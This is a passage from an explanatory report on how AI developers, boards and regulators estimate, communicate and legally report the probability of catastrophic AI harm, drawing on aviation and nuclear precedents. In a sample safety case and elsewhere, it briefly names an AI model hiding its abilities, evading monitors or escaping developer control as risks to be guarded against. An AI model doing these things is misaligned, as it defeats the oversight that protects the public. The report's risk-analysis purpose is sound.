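The difference can change a decision even when the probability stays the same. In the illustrative case, C has a yearly probability of exactly 1 in 100,000. Suppose instead that specialists see a 10% chance that the model has a hidden defect, which would make C's probability 1 in 10,000, and a 90% chance that it has none and C is impossible. The average is still 1 in 100,000, so the company should still buy the 50-million-dollar precaution from the first section. But a study that would reveal whether the defect exists would now be worth up to 45 million dollars in the first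 year, because it would have a 90% chance of saving the company the cost of the precaution. In the original case, the study would be worth nothing. A board that sees only "1 in 100,000" can't tell whether to pay for more research.

### When the argument might be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. A decision maker needs the total probability, which is

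P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a developer's analysis puts C's yearly probability at 1 in 10 million. The board thinks there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the analysis, and that C's probability would be 1 in 1,000 if there were one. The total is

0.0000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the developer's figure. The developer's figure implies 0.1 expected deaths a year and justifies spending at most 1 million dollars on preventing C. The total implies ten deaths and justifies 100 million.

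About 99% of the total comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer refined its analysis until the headline fell to 1 in 10 billion, the total would drop by only 1%. Halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total, so having a second team check the work could help much more than building a more detailed model.

Retraction rates offer a rough check on whether a 1% chance of a flaw is too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious errors is probably higher. But a company may check a risk analysis more carefully than most scientists check a paper.

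Ord and colleagues sort the possible errors into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

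A case from particle physics is closer to AI, because critics feared that a new machine might destroy the world. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

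The argument did have a gap, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, and nobody would be here to notice if they had. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this. Their estimate was below 1 in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean the danger is real.

For the larger collider at CERN, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human reasoning is nearly that reliable, so the number is mostly an estimate of the risk assuming the physics is right.

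Doubt should lower an estimate near the middle of the scale as often as it raises it, but an estimate of 1 in 10 million has almost no room to fall and much more room to rise. Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own method. If a reader accepted their correction from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million, but then learned there was a 90% chance that the method was wrong, the reader should still end up at about 1 in 10 million.

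A more serious difficulty is that someone has to estimate the probability of harm if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that for CERN's collider "we really have very little idea" what that probability is. The table shows how much the total probability of harm depends on this estimate when the headline figure is 1 in 10 million.

| Chance of a flaw | Harm if flawed: 1 in a million | Harm if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Harm if flawed: 1 in 10 |
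|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 9.9 million | 1 in 909,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9.2 million | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 5.3 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

A board can make the question easier by asking what it would believe without the analysis. For AI, it could use outside forecasts, such as the experts' rate of about 0.07% a year for a catastrophe far larger than C. That figure covers everybody's AI, so one company's share should be smaller. Still, 1 in 1,000 is not an absurd starting point, while 1 in 10 is hard to defend. The board also needs to judge how likely the analysis is to be flawed, and reviewers can help. METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk is a reason to put the chance of a flaw well above 1%.

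### What an average of experts hides

The same problem arises when specialists disagree. Suppose half of a panel puts the yearly probability of a million deaths at 1 in 10,000 and the other half puts it at 1 in 10 million. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is about 1 in 20,000. The geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates together and takes the appropriate root, is about 1 in 316,000. At 10 million dollars per life, preventing the event is worth 500 million dollars a year using the arithmetic mean and 32 million using the geometric mean. A company choosing between these two averages would therefore buy the 50-million-dollar precaution only if it used the arithmetic mean.

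The arithmetic mean makes sense if the two halves of the panel hold rival theories, one of which is right, and the board has no idea which. It is then the same as the flawed-argument formula with a 50% chance that the more optimistic theory is flawed. But one extreme answer can decide the mean. If 99 experts say 1 in 10 million and one says 10%, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 1,000.

The geometric mean works well when experts look at the same evidence and make proportional errors, so that each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. In the panel of 100 it gives 1 in 8.7 million, so the one pessimist hardly affects it. But a single expert who answers "zero" makes the whole average zero. The geometric mean is also better as an estimate of the typical answer than as a guide to expected loss, because underestimating the risk tenfold loses many more lives than overestimating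 it tenfold saves.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median, on which extreme answers from either side have little effect. But the median can be unstable when a panel is split. If six of eleven experts say 1 in 10 million and five say 1 in 10,000, the median is 1 in 10 million. If one of the six switches to 1 in 10,000, the median rises a thousandfold.

None of these averages reveals the split, and real judgments do sometimes cluster. De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, found that people's estimates of the chance of a flood over a long period formed two groups. In such cases, the average can fall between the groups, where few people's answers lie. The study covered ordinary people, not experts, but a board should want to know if its advisers are divided in the same way. If the board saw both answers,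 it could ask what the two groups disagree about and whether a test could settle it. It should also ask how independent the experts are, because ten people who all rely on one company's test results provide little more evidence than one.

### Do people trust a range?

Specialists often leave out their doubts because they fear looking incompetent. The best evidence suggests this fear is exaggerated, at least for numerical ranges. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people, or a sentence saying the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

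Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 for people who saw the estimate alone, 4.31 for those who also saw the range and 3.51 for those who read the sentence. The small drop for the range was not statistically significant. People who saw the range also trusted the report's writers as much as people who saw only the estimate did. The table combines the first four experiments and reports effect sizes as Cohen's d, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

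| Effect compared with an estimate alone | Adding a range | Adding a sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment used a real article on the BBC News website. Readers who saw that unemployment was 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure slightly less certain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. The topic's politics did not seem to change the effect of showing a range. In an experiment on migration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less overall, but seeing a range affected them in the same way as other people.

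In experiments, calling a figure "estimated" did not make people see it as any less certain, so a developer who relies on that word has probably not disclosed its doubts at all. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around a number, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not change detectably. A minister might therefore notice that an AI estimate has a range but not that the range spans a factor of a thousand.

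Other studies also found little harm from ranges. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,519 people in several countries about COVID-19 statistics and found that a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. In a Stanford experiment that PreventionWeb describes, adding a best and a worst case to a forecast of sea-level rise increased the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points.

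These ranges were much narrower than those for AI catastrophe. The widest that van der Bles and colleagues used for unemployment was 17,000 to 215,000, about a thirteenfold difference, and most were far narrower. People might well lose confidence in an expert whose highest estimate is a thousand times the lowest. The experiments also did not measure whether people made good decisions, which trust does not guarantee.

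A range may change decisions through ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn whether red or black wins, even though the second can't hold fewer than 50 of both colours. A 2015 review by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen found that people typically avoid ambiguity about unlikely losses but often accept it when losses are likely. If executives also avoid ambiguity about unlikely losses, they will spend more on preventing C when they see a range than when they see a single number in the middle of it.

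Some of that extra caution would be justified. Suppose the true probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 on a logarithmic scale. The midpoint on that scale is 1 in 10,000, but the average probability is about 1 in 4,650, because the high values raise the average more than the low values reduce it. A board could therefore reasonably spend twice as much after seeing the range as it would after seeing only the midpoint.

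### Rating confidence separately

The IPCC rates confidence in a finding on a separate scale from likelihood. Under its 2010 guidance, climate scientists rate their confidence from "very low" to "very high", according to the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. They generally give a likelihood only when they have enough confidence in the finding. American intelligence analysts also use both scales, but their rules forbid them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, in case readers confuse the two.

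Rating confidence separately from risk prevents the ambiguity in Anthropic's August change of rating, when greater doubt alone could move the risk from "very low" to "low". A confidence rating can also show what a range leaves out, such as whether the estimate rests on ten careful tests or one survey. But it doesn't show how far off the estimate could be. With "one in 10 million, low confidence", the true probability might be twice as high or ten thousand times as high. To decide on spending, the board needs the range as well as the rating.

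### Showing the argument

A safety case sets out the reasoning behind a claim of safety, so that readers can look for the weak points themselves. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan call the debate about applying them to frontier AI "nascent". Engineers usually build a safety case as a tree, with a main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. A simple case for training a new model might look like this.

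| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Main claim | This training run poses less than a 1 in a million yearly chance of event C |
| Supporting claims | The model cannot leave its test environment; monitors would catch an attempt; staff could stop the run in time |
| Evidence | Attacks by a team of hackers; planted misbehaviour that monitors had to find; timed shutdown drills |
| Assumptions | The model is not hiding its abilities; nobody steals a copy |

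The arrangement of the claims matters as much as their number. A mistake in any of the three supporting claims defeats the main claim if it needs them all, but all three must be wrong if each would be enough to keep people safe. Physicists used the second arrangement to argue that CERN's collider was safe. They first argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably be electrically charged, and natural ones of the same kind would have stopped inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. If that was wrong too, dense stars would have captured such black holes and died much younger than the stars astronomers observe. Ord and colleagues praise this structure, but they wanted more analysis before anyone relied on it.

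In its September guidelines for frontier training, OpenAI admits that AI's complexity makes it hard to bring safety cases up to the standard of those in aviation or nuclear power. The safety cases should cover how the company trains a model to behave well, contains it, and monitors what it does.

Much of the protection in OpenAI's guidelines would come from people challenging the written case for a training run. The journalist Bu (卜) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the case and independently assesses the risk. The training team must respond, and then senior research and safety leaders review the case, each with the power to veto the run. If staff later find a problem that might undermine the case, such as a new security hole, the company must start its plan to pause all the affected training. The run must also pause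 automatically if nobody acknowledges an important safety alert in time. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

The dissent is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Such bias is the main objection to safety cases, because the people who write one usually want the project to go ahead. In 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with a 30-year record was safe anyway.

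Ord and colleagues recommend a stronger check than a single dissent, with two teams that criticise each other's work over several rounds. One team would try to estimate the risk objectively, and the other would try to show that the danger is real. Ord and colleagues also want independent groups to reproduce the results. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the dissenter is a colleague of the people running the project and may hesitate to stop it.

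Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, argue that such hesitation is a growing problem. OpenAI had dismissed all three from its safety staff the week before, and Wang had co-led its work on safety cases. They call the freedom to work with outside experts without fear "itself an essential safety mechanism", and worry that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are in a dispute with the company, so their account calls for some caution. But a dissent is only useful if it is candid, and an outside reviewer whom OpenAI could not dismiss could write candidly more easily.

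The other objection is that nobody agrees how to turn doubts about an argument into a probability. Suppose a safety case depends on 20 claims and reviewers are 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 claims are true is about 82%. If the doubts all come from one shared worry, such as whether the model is hiding its abilities, that chance could be as high as 99%. Using the earlier figures of 1 in 10 million if the argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed, the total risk would be about 1 in 5,500 with independent doubts and could be as low as 1 in 100,000 with a shared one. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that the methods could give implausible answers.

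An executive therefore can't learn the size of the risk from a safety case, however good it is, but can learn which assumption matters most and who has tried to disprove it. That is enough to decide what the next team of testers should examine. Deciding whether the remaining risk is worth taking still requires somebody to estimate it.

### Should anyone put a number on it?

Some people think nobody should put a probability on AI catastrophe. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that chances people can measure, such as those in a casino, differ fundamentally from uncertainty they can't. On this view, a probability of AI catastrophe is closer to an opinion than a measurement, and the false precision that worried Kent's "poets" tends to get worse as people repeat the figure. The specialist's caveats fill a page in the original report, shrink to a sentence in the summary and are gone by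 the time a minister quotes the number. A company that wants to proceed can also choose a convenient value for the chance that the estimate is flawed.

The reply is that decision makers still make the judgment even if they refuse to write it down. If a board accepts a value of 10 million dollars per life and the cost-loss rule, then by declining to spend 50 million dollars a year on preventing C, it acts as though C's probability were below 1 in 200,000. If nobody has stated that number, nobody can challenge it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar argument about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials either. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgments.

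Critics worry that this reasoning could let anyone stop a project by imagining a disaster so large that even a tiny probability of it matters. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Ord and colleagues reply that most imagined disasters, such as a dropped pencil ending the world, have no plausible mechanism, and that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer for AI as a whole but a weaker one for a single model release, which might change the total risk by less than 1 in 10,000. Even a change that small, though, is far above the probabilities that make Pascal's mugging a puzzle.

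*Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that experts who sound too sure can make decision makers overconfident, while experts who hedge too much can lose influence to people who make bolder claims. This supports giving a number and stating how uncertain it is, rather than giving either a number alone or a vague phrase.

Experts who won't commit to a probability may still be able to say whether it is high enough to justify the cost of a precaution. With the divided panel, the board has to settle the disagreement only for precautions that cost between $1 million and $1 billion a year.

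## What do laws and regulators require AI developers to report?

Laws in Europe and the United States now require the largest AI developers to assess and report on the risk of catastrophe, even if their experts don't feel able to give a number. The European Union's rules require an estimate of probability and severity but allow developers to express it in words. California's and New York's laws define a catastrophe by its size and don't require a probability. None of these laws sets a numerical limit on how likely a catastrophe is allowed to be.

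| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
| Start date | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Harms that count | "Systemic risks", including four that every signatory must assess | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same as California |
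| Probability | Required by the Code, in words or numbers | Not required | Not required |
| Who receives the reports | The European Commission's AI Office | The public and the state's emergency office | The public and a new state office |
| Strongest power | Recalling a model | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

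California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The blog post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved (Mayer Brown, 2025).

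According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

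In the illustrative case, event A causes 10 deaths, so it meets this definition only if it also seriously injures at least 41 people. Events B and C both count, and the chance of one or the other is about 1 in 990 a year. California's definition sets no limit on that chance. Both events would still count if it were 1 in 10, and a developer could still legally release the model as long as it published the required documents and followed its own framework. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also set a threshold of 50 deaths, but it added that a frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year was intolerable.

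Only the words "foreseeable and material" in the definition concern likelihood. "Foreseeable" excludes harms that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, and "material" excludes risks too slight to matter, but the law gives no figure for either. American courts have faced a similar problem in securities law, which bars companies from misleading investors about material facts, including facts about events that might never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether merger talks are material depends on both the probability of the merger and its importance to the company. If a court read SB 53 the same way, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths could be material even if the same chance of 51 deaths was not, but a court might not apply that test. A developer that considered C too remote to be material could also leave it out of its assessment without publishing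 the probability behind that decision.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. This rule is sensible, but it gives company lawyers a reason to prefer words to numbers. If a company's own tests pointed to a risk of 1 in 10,000, a prosecutor could prove a published claim of "1 in 10 million" false much more easily than a claim of "very low".

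The public sees less about models that a company uses only internally. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 made these summaries confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lower maximum is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the main duties cover. The state's attorney general can seek the penalty in court, but SB 53 doesn't let the attorney general or the emergency office block a release on the grounds that it is too risky.

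New York came closer to setting a limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. "Unreasonable" is vague, but a court could have ruled that a particular risk was too high. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after she and legislators agreed to remove the ban and replace most of the text with language close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive their disclosures and can write further rules, so it might eventually ask for probabilities.

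### What Europe's Code accepts as an estimate

The EU's AI Act defines risk as safety engineers do, by the probability and severity of harm. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, large-scale risks specific to such models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), this duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could demand information, inspect models and order recalls from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

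Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must demonstrate compliance in another way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code, so the Code's exact wording matters.

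Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, they "will estimate the probability and severity of harm". They may use a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or "other adequate formats", and the estimate may be quantitative, qualitative or something in between. The table shows events B and C in these formats, with deaths converted to dollars at $10 million per life.

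| Format | Event B | Event C |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "Critical" | "Critical" |
| Qualitative matrix | "Probability: unlikely" × "impact: high" | "Probability: unlikely" × "impact: high" |
| Quantitative matrix | 0.03–0.3% × $3–30 billion | 0.0003–0.003% × $3–30 trillion |
| Probability distribution | 0.101% chance of at least 2,000 deaths | 0.001% chance of at least a million deaths |

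The first two formats can completely hide the difference between B and C. The third preserves it if the bands at the far end are narrow enough, although Cox's other criticisms of matrices still apply. A developer can also reduce its estimate of probability and severity to one word, since the Code gives "moderate" and "critical" as examples of an acceptable score. The AI Office could object that one word isn't "adequate" for a particular risk, but the developer could point to those examples.

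There are reasons for the Code's flexibility. Nobody has a good way to calculate the probability that a model will manipulate an election, and a developer forced to give one might invent it. But the Code also requires risk estimation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". If one company publishes credible numerical estimates for cyberattacks, the AI Office could argue that qualitative descriptions from its rivals are no longer enough. This could gradually raise the standard, but only if the Office is willing to insist on it.

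### Who decides what is acceptable?

Under the Code, a developer may proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess the risks again. This is much stricter than California's law, but the developer writes its own test of acceptability and justifies it to the AI Office.

The test must use measurable risk tiers defined by a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Developers may add risk estimates to the tiers, but for the four risks that every developer must assess, the estimates can't replace capabilities. A company that wanted to start from a limit on the probability of harm, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, would still have to translate it into capability thresholds. The Code therefore requires the most common current practice, whose main weakness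 is that a capability doesn't determine the chance of harm.

A developer must find both the overall risk and each separate risk acceptable. This helps prevent a large risk from being made to look acceptable by splitting it into many small ones. But if a developer rates each risk in words rather than numbers, it can't add them up, and the AI Office can't check its conclusion about the overall risk.

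The Code also requires a safety margin, because a model's abilities may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of them, or attackers may get round the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, but developers should consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Suppose a company would accept a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of event C, but knows that its past estimates were sometimes ten times too low. A tenfold margin would require an estimate of 1 in a million or less, so the illustrative model would pass only without the margin. It is much less clear what a tenfold margin would mean for a tier such as "provides substantial help to small groups".

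Before releasing a model, the developer must send the AI Office a report that includes its risk estimates, a detailed justification for going ahead and the conditions under which that justification would stop holding. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. This is close to the comparison that the cost-loss rule requires, but its usefulness depends on how the developer expresses the risks. If the report only says that the risk falls from "high" to "moderate", decision makers can't tell whether the safeguards prevent half the expected deaths or 99% of them.

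The Code requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and suggests giving the estimate as a time range or probability distribution. These dates are also uncertain and depend on judgment, so uncertainty alone can't explain why the Code lets developers describe the chance of harm with a word instead of a number.

The reports' effect will depend on the people who read them. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They praised the existing employees but said constant urgent deadlines left nobody free to study where the technology was heading. An understaffed office could confirm that a report contains every required heading but would struggle to challenge the developer's estimates.

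### How OpenAI complies

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the company's framework under California's law and the public summary of its EU framework. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It expresses these estimates "where appropriate and practicable" as tiers that describe what a model can do, and publishes no probabilities. The AI Office may see more in the full version and in reports on particular models.

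The tiers resemble OpenAI's existing capability thresholds. The highest tier for cyberattacks has nearly the same wording as the Critical threshold that Astra met, and the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons closely follows the High threshold. Neither the tiers nor the thresholds account for who can use a model or how well it is guarded, so it is doubtful that the tiers are estimates of probability. But the Code's wording on formats is loose enough to give OpenAI a good defence.

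OpenAI applies a safety margin to capabilities. It treats a model's test results as a lower bound on what the model can do, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Its slowdown of work on Astra in August followed the same principle. The margin protects against underestimating what a model can do, but not against other errors, such as underestimating the number of attackers.

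Manipulation is a bigger gap. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and lists no tiers for it because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may well be right, but the Code requires tiers for all four of its compulsory risks, including manipulation.

OpenAI also now has two definitions of a very severe harm. Its governance framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which largely follows California's law. Its Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths, so an accident that killed 500 people would count only under the governance framework. OpenAI explains that the two documents have different purposes, but an official who reads that a model's "severe" risks are acceptable needs to know which definition applies.

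A developer can have all the required documents without being safe. METR (2025) published a safety framework template that companies can copy and fill in, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on California's law. METR said it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

### Where aviation got one in a billion

Aviation law also states its safety standard in words, but regulators have attached a number to them. American rules require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems be "extremely improbable", which official guidance explains as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight-hour. In a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, a failure with a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour would happen about once a century.

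Regulators based the number on accident records and a rough calculation. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million flight-hours from all system failures combined. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, an admittedly arbitrary figure, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave one per billion flight-hours for each.

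Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers measure how often the parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together, using the same kinds of diagram as the Reactor Safety Study. As well as this calculation, regulators require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Because airlines report faults and investigators study crashes, regulators can find out when an assumption was wrong.

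Sometimes an accident is the first sign that a risk assessment was wrong. When Boeing assessed the 737 MAX, it rated an unwanted activation of a new flight-control system as "major", well below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The system contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The limit of one in a billion applies only to failures rated catastrophic, so it did not cover this one. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that staff will notice a misbehaving model in time.

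### Britain's nuclear limits

British regulators reached their figures by comparing nuclear power with other risks. The Health and Safety Executive judged that a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death was about the most that workers in dangerous jobs should face. It set a stricter limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, because others impose the risk on them. Regulators would not usually demand further reductions once the risk was below about 1 in a million. Between that level and the relevant limit, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

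This wide middle range makes the limits easier to use with imperfect estimates. If an operator estimates the risk at 1 in 100,000 and is wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the plant is still between the two limits and the operator's duty is the same. With a single limit at 1 in 100,000, the decision would depend on that error.

These limits concern the risk to one person, so applying them directly to an AI catastrophe would be badly misleading. The illustrative case has 12.2 expected deaths a year among about 8 billion people, so the average person's annual risk is about 1 in 660 million. That is roughly 650 times lower than the 1 in a million that British regulators regard as broadly acceptable. Yet if AI exposed everyone on Earth to a 1 in a million risk, about 8,000 people would be expected to die each year.

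Nuclear regulators have a separate target for accidents that kill 100 or more people, including those who die later from radiation. The chance of such an accident should be no higher than 1 in 100,000 a year, and ideally below 1 in 10 million. Events B and C together are about 100 times as likely as the higher figure allows. Like this target, an AI limit would need to apply to the total harm from an event, as the lines on an F-N curve do.

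### Should governments set a limit for AI?

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, though researchers should inform the decision. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI safety, and its AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation to test their models.

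The committee is right about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Under Europe's Code, a developer that profits from releasing a model also proposes how much risk the public should accept from it. A published limit would let voters see the choice and object to it. It would also apply equally to every company, so a careful developer wouldn't lose business to one willing to accept more risk. Britain already has numerical standards for chemical plants and reactors, and it is hard to see why AI should be exempt in principle if it could kill as many people.

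The practical objections are much stronger. Nobody can measure how often a terrorist group will try to misuse a model that doesn't exist yet in the way that aircraft engineers can measure how often a valve sticks. A limit also encourages low estimates, so it might give official approval to numbers that deserve little trust.

A government would also have to decide which number to compare with the limit. Suppose it borrowed the nuclear target of 1 in 100,000 a year, and a developer's experts gave a range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 316,000, which meets the target, but the top of the range exceeds it by a factor of ten. If the probability is equally likely to be anywhere in the range on that scale, the average is about 1 in 69,000, which also exceeds the target. Using the midpoint would therefore understate the expected deaths. Requiring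 the whole range to meet the target would be the most cautious rule, but it might block almost any advanced model until the science improves.

The limit would also have to specify what it covers, such as a single model or all models together. If each model were allowed a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and companies ran 50 of them, the total chance could reach 1 in 2,000. Aviation regulators handled this by setting an overall limit and dividing it among the possible failures. An AI regulator could divide an overall limit among developers, but would have to decide what to do when a new company arrived.

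Several of the committee's other gaps concern the powers that made limits workable elsewhere, including legal access to models, independent checks on safety claims, compulsory incident reports and the authority to halt a release. Without these powers, a numerical limit would do little, because a regulator would have to accept whatever figure the company supplied. Even a rough limit could be useful if inspectors could examine the assumptions behind an estimate and demand better evidence for the weakest.

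*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from the same month, would instead start with a common hazard scale. Standards officials, national laboratories, and security and health agencies would define levels of danger for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners with full access to the leading companies' models would work inside those companies to check that the safeguards matched the level of danger.

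The proposal is modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Officials assign a nuclear site to a category mainly by how much harm its radioactive material could do if it escaped. They don't first need to agree on the chance of an escape, so this kind of scale is much quicker to introduce than a limit on probability. It would also let ministers compare companies, which they can't do with today's capability thresholds because these differ so much from one company to another.

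However, a hazard level, like a capability threshold, doesn't give the chance of harm once the safeguards are in place. The officials who choose the safeguards for each level must still decide how much risk may remain. If they require safeguards that stop 99% of attacks instead of 99.9%, they accept ten times as many successful attacks, even if they never write down a number. Incidents could help them set the levels for ordinary cyberattacks, but there are no incidents to test a level meant for an event like C. For that level, they could publish the yearly probability they aimed for and the assumptions that connect it to the safeguards.

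## Do officials and executives act on what they are shown?

Most experiments on formats for presenting risk tested students, patients or members of the public. Researchers have studied people who make high-stakes decisions for a living much less, and the studies of officials below did not ask about AI. The military officers, politicians and aid officials in those studies made many of the same mistakes as everyone else. A good estimate can also fail to reach the decision maker if someone along the way would gain from a lower one.

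### Do numbers make officials reckless?

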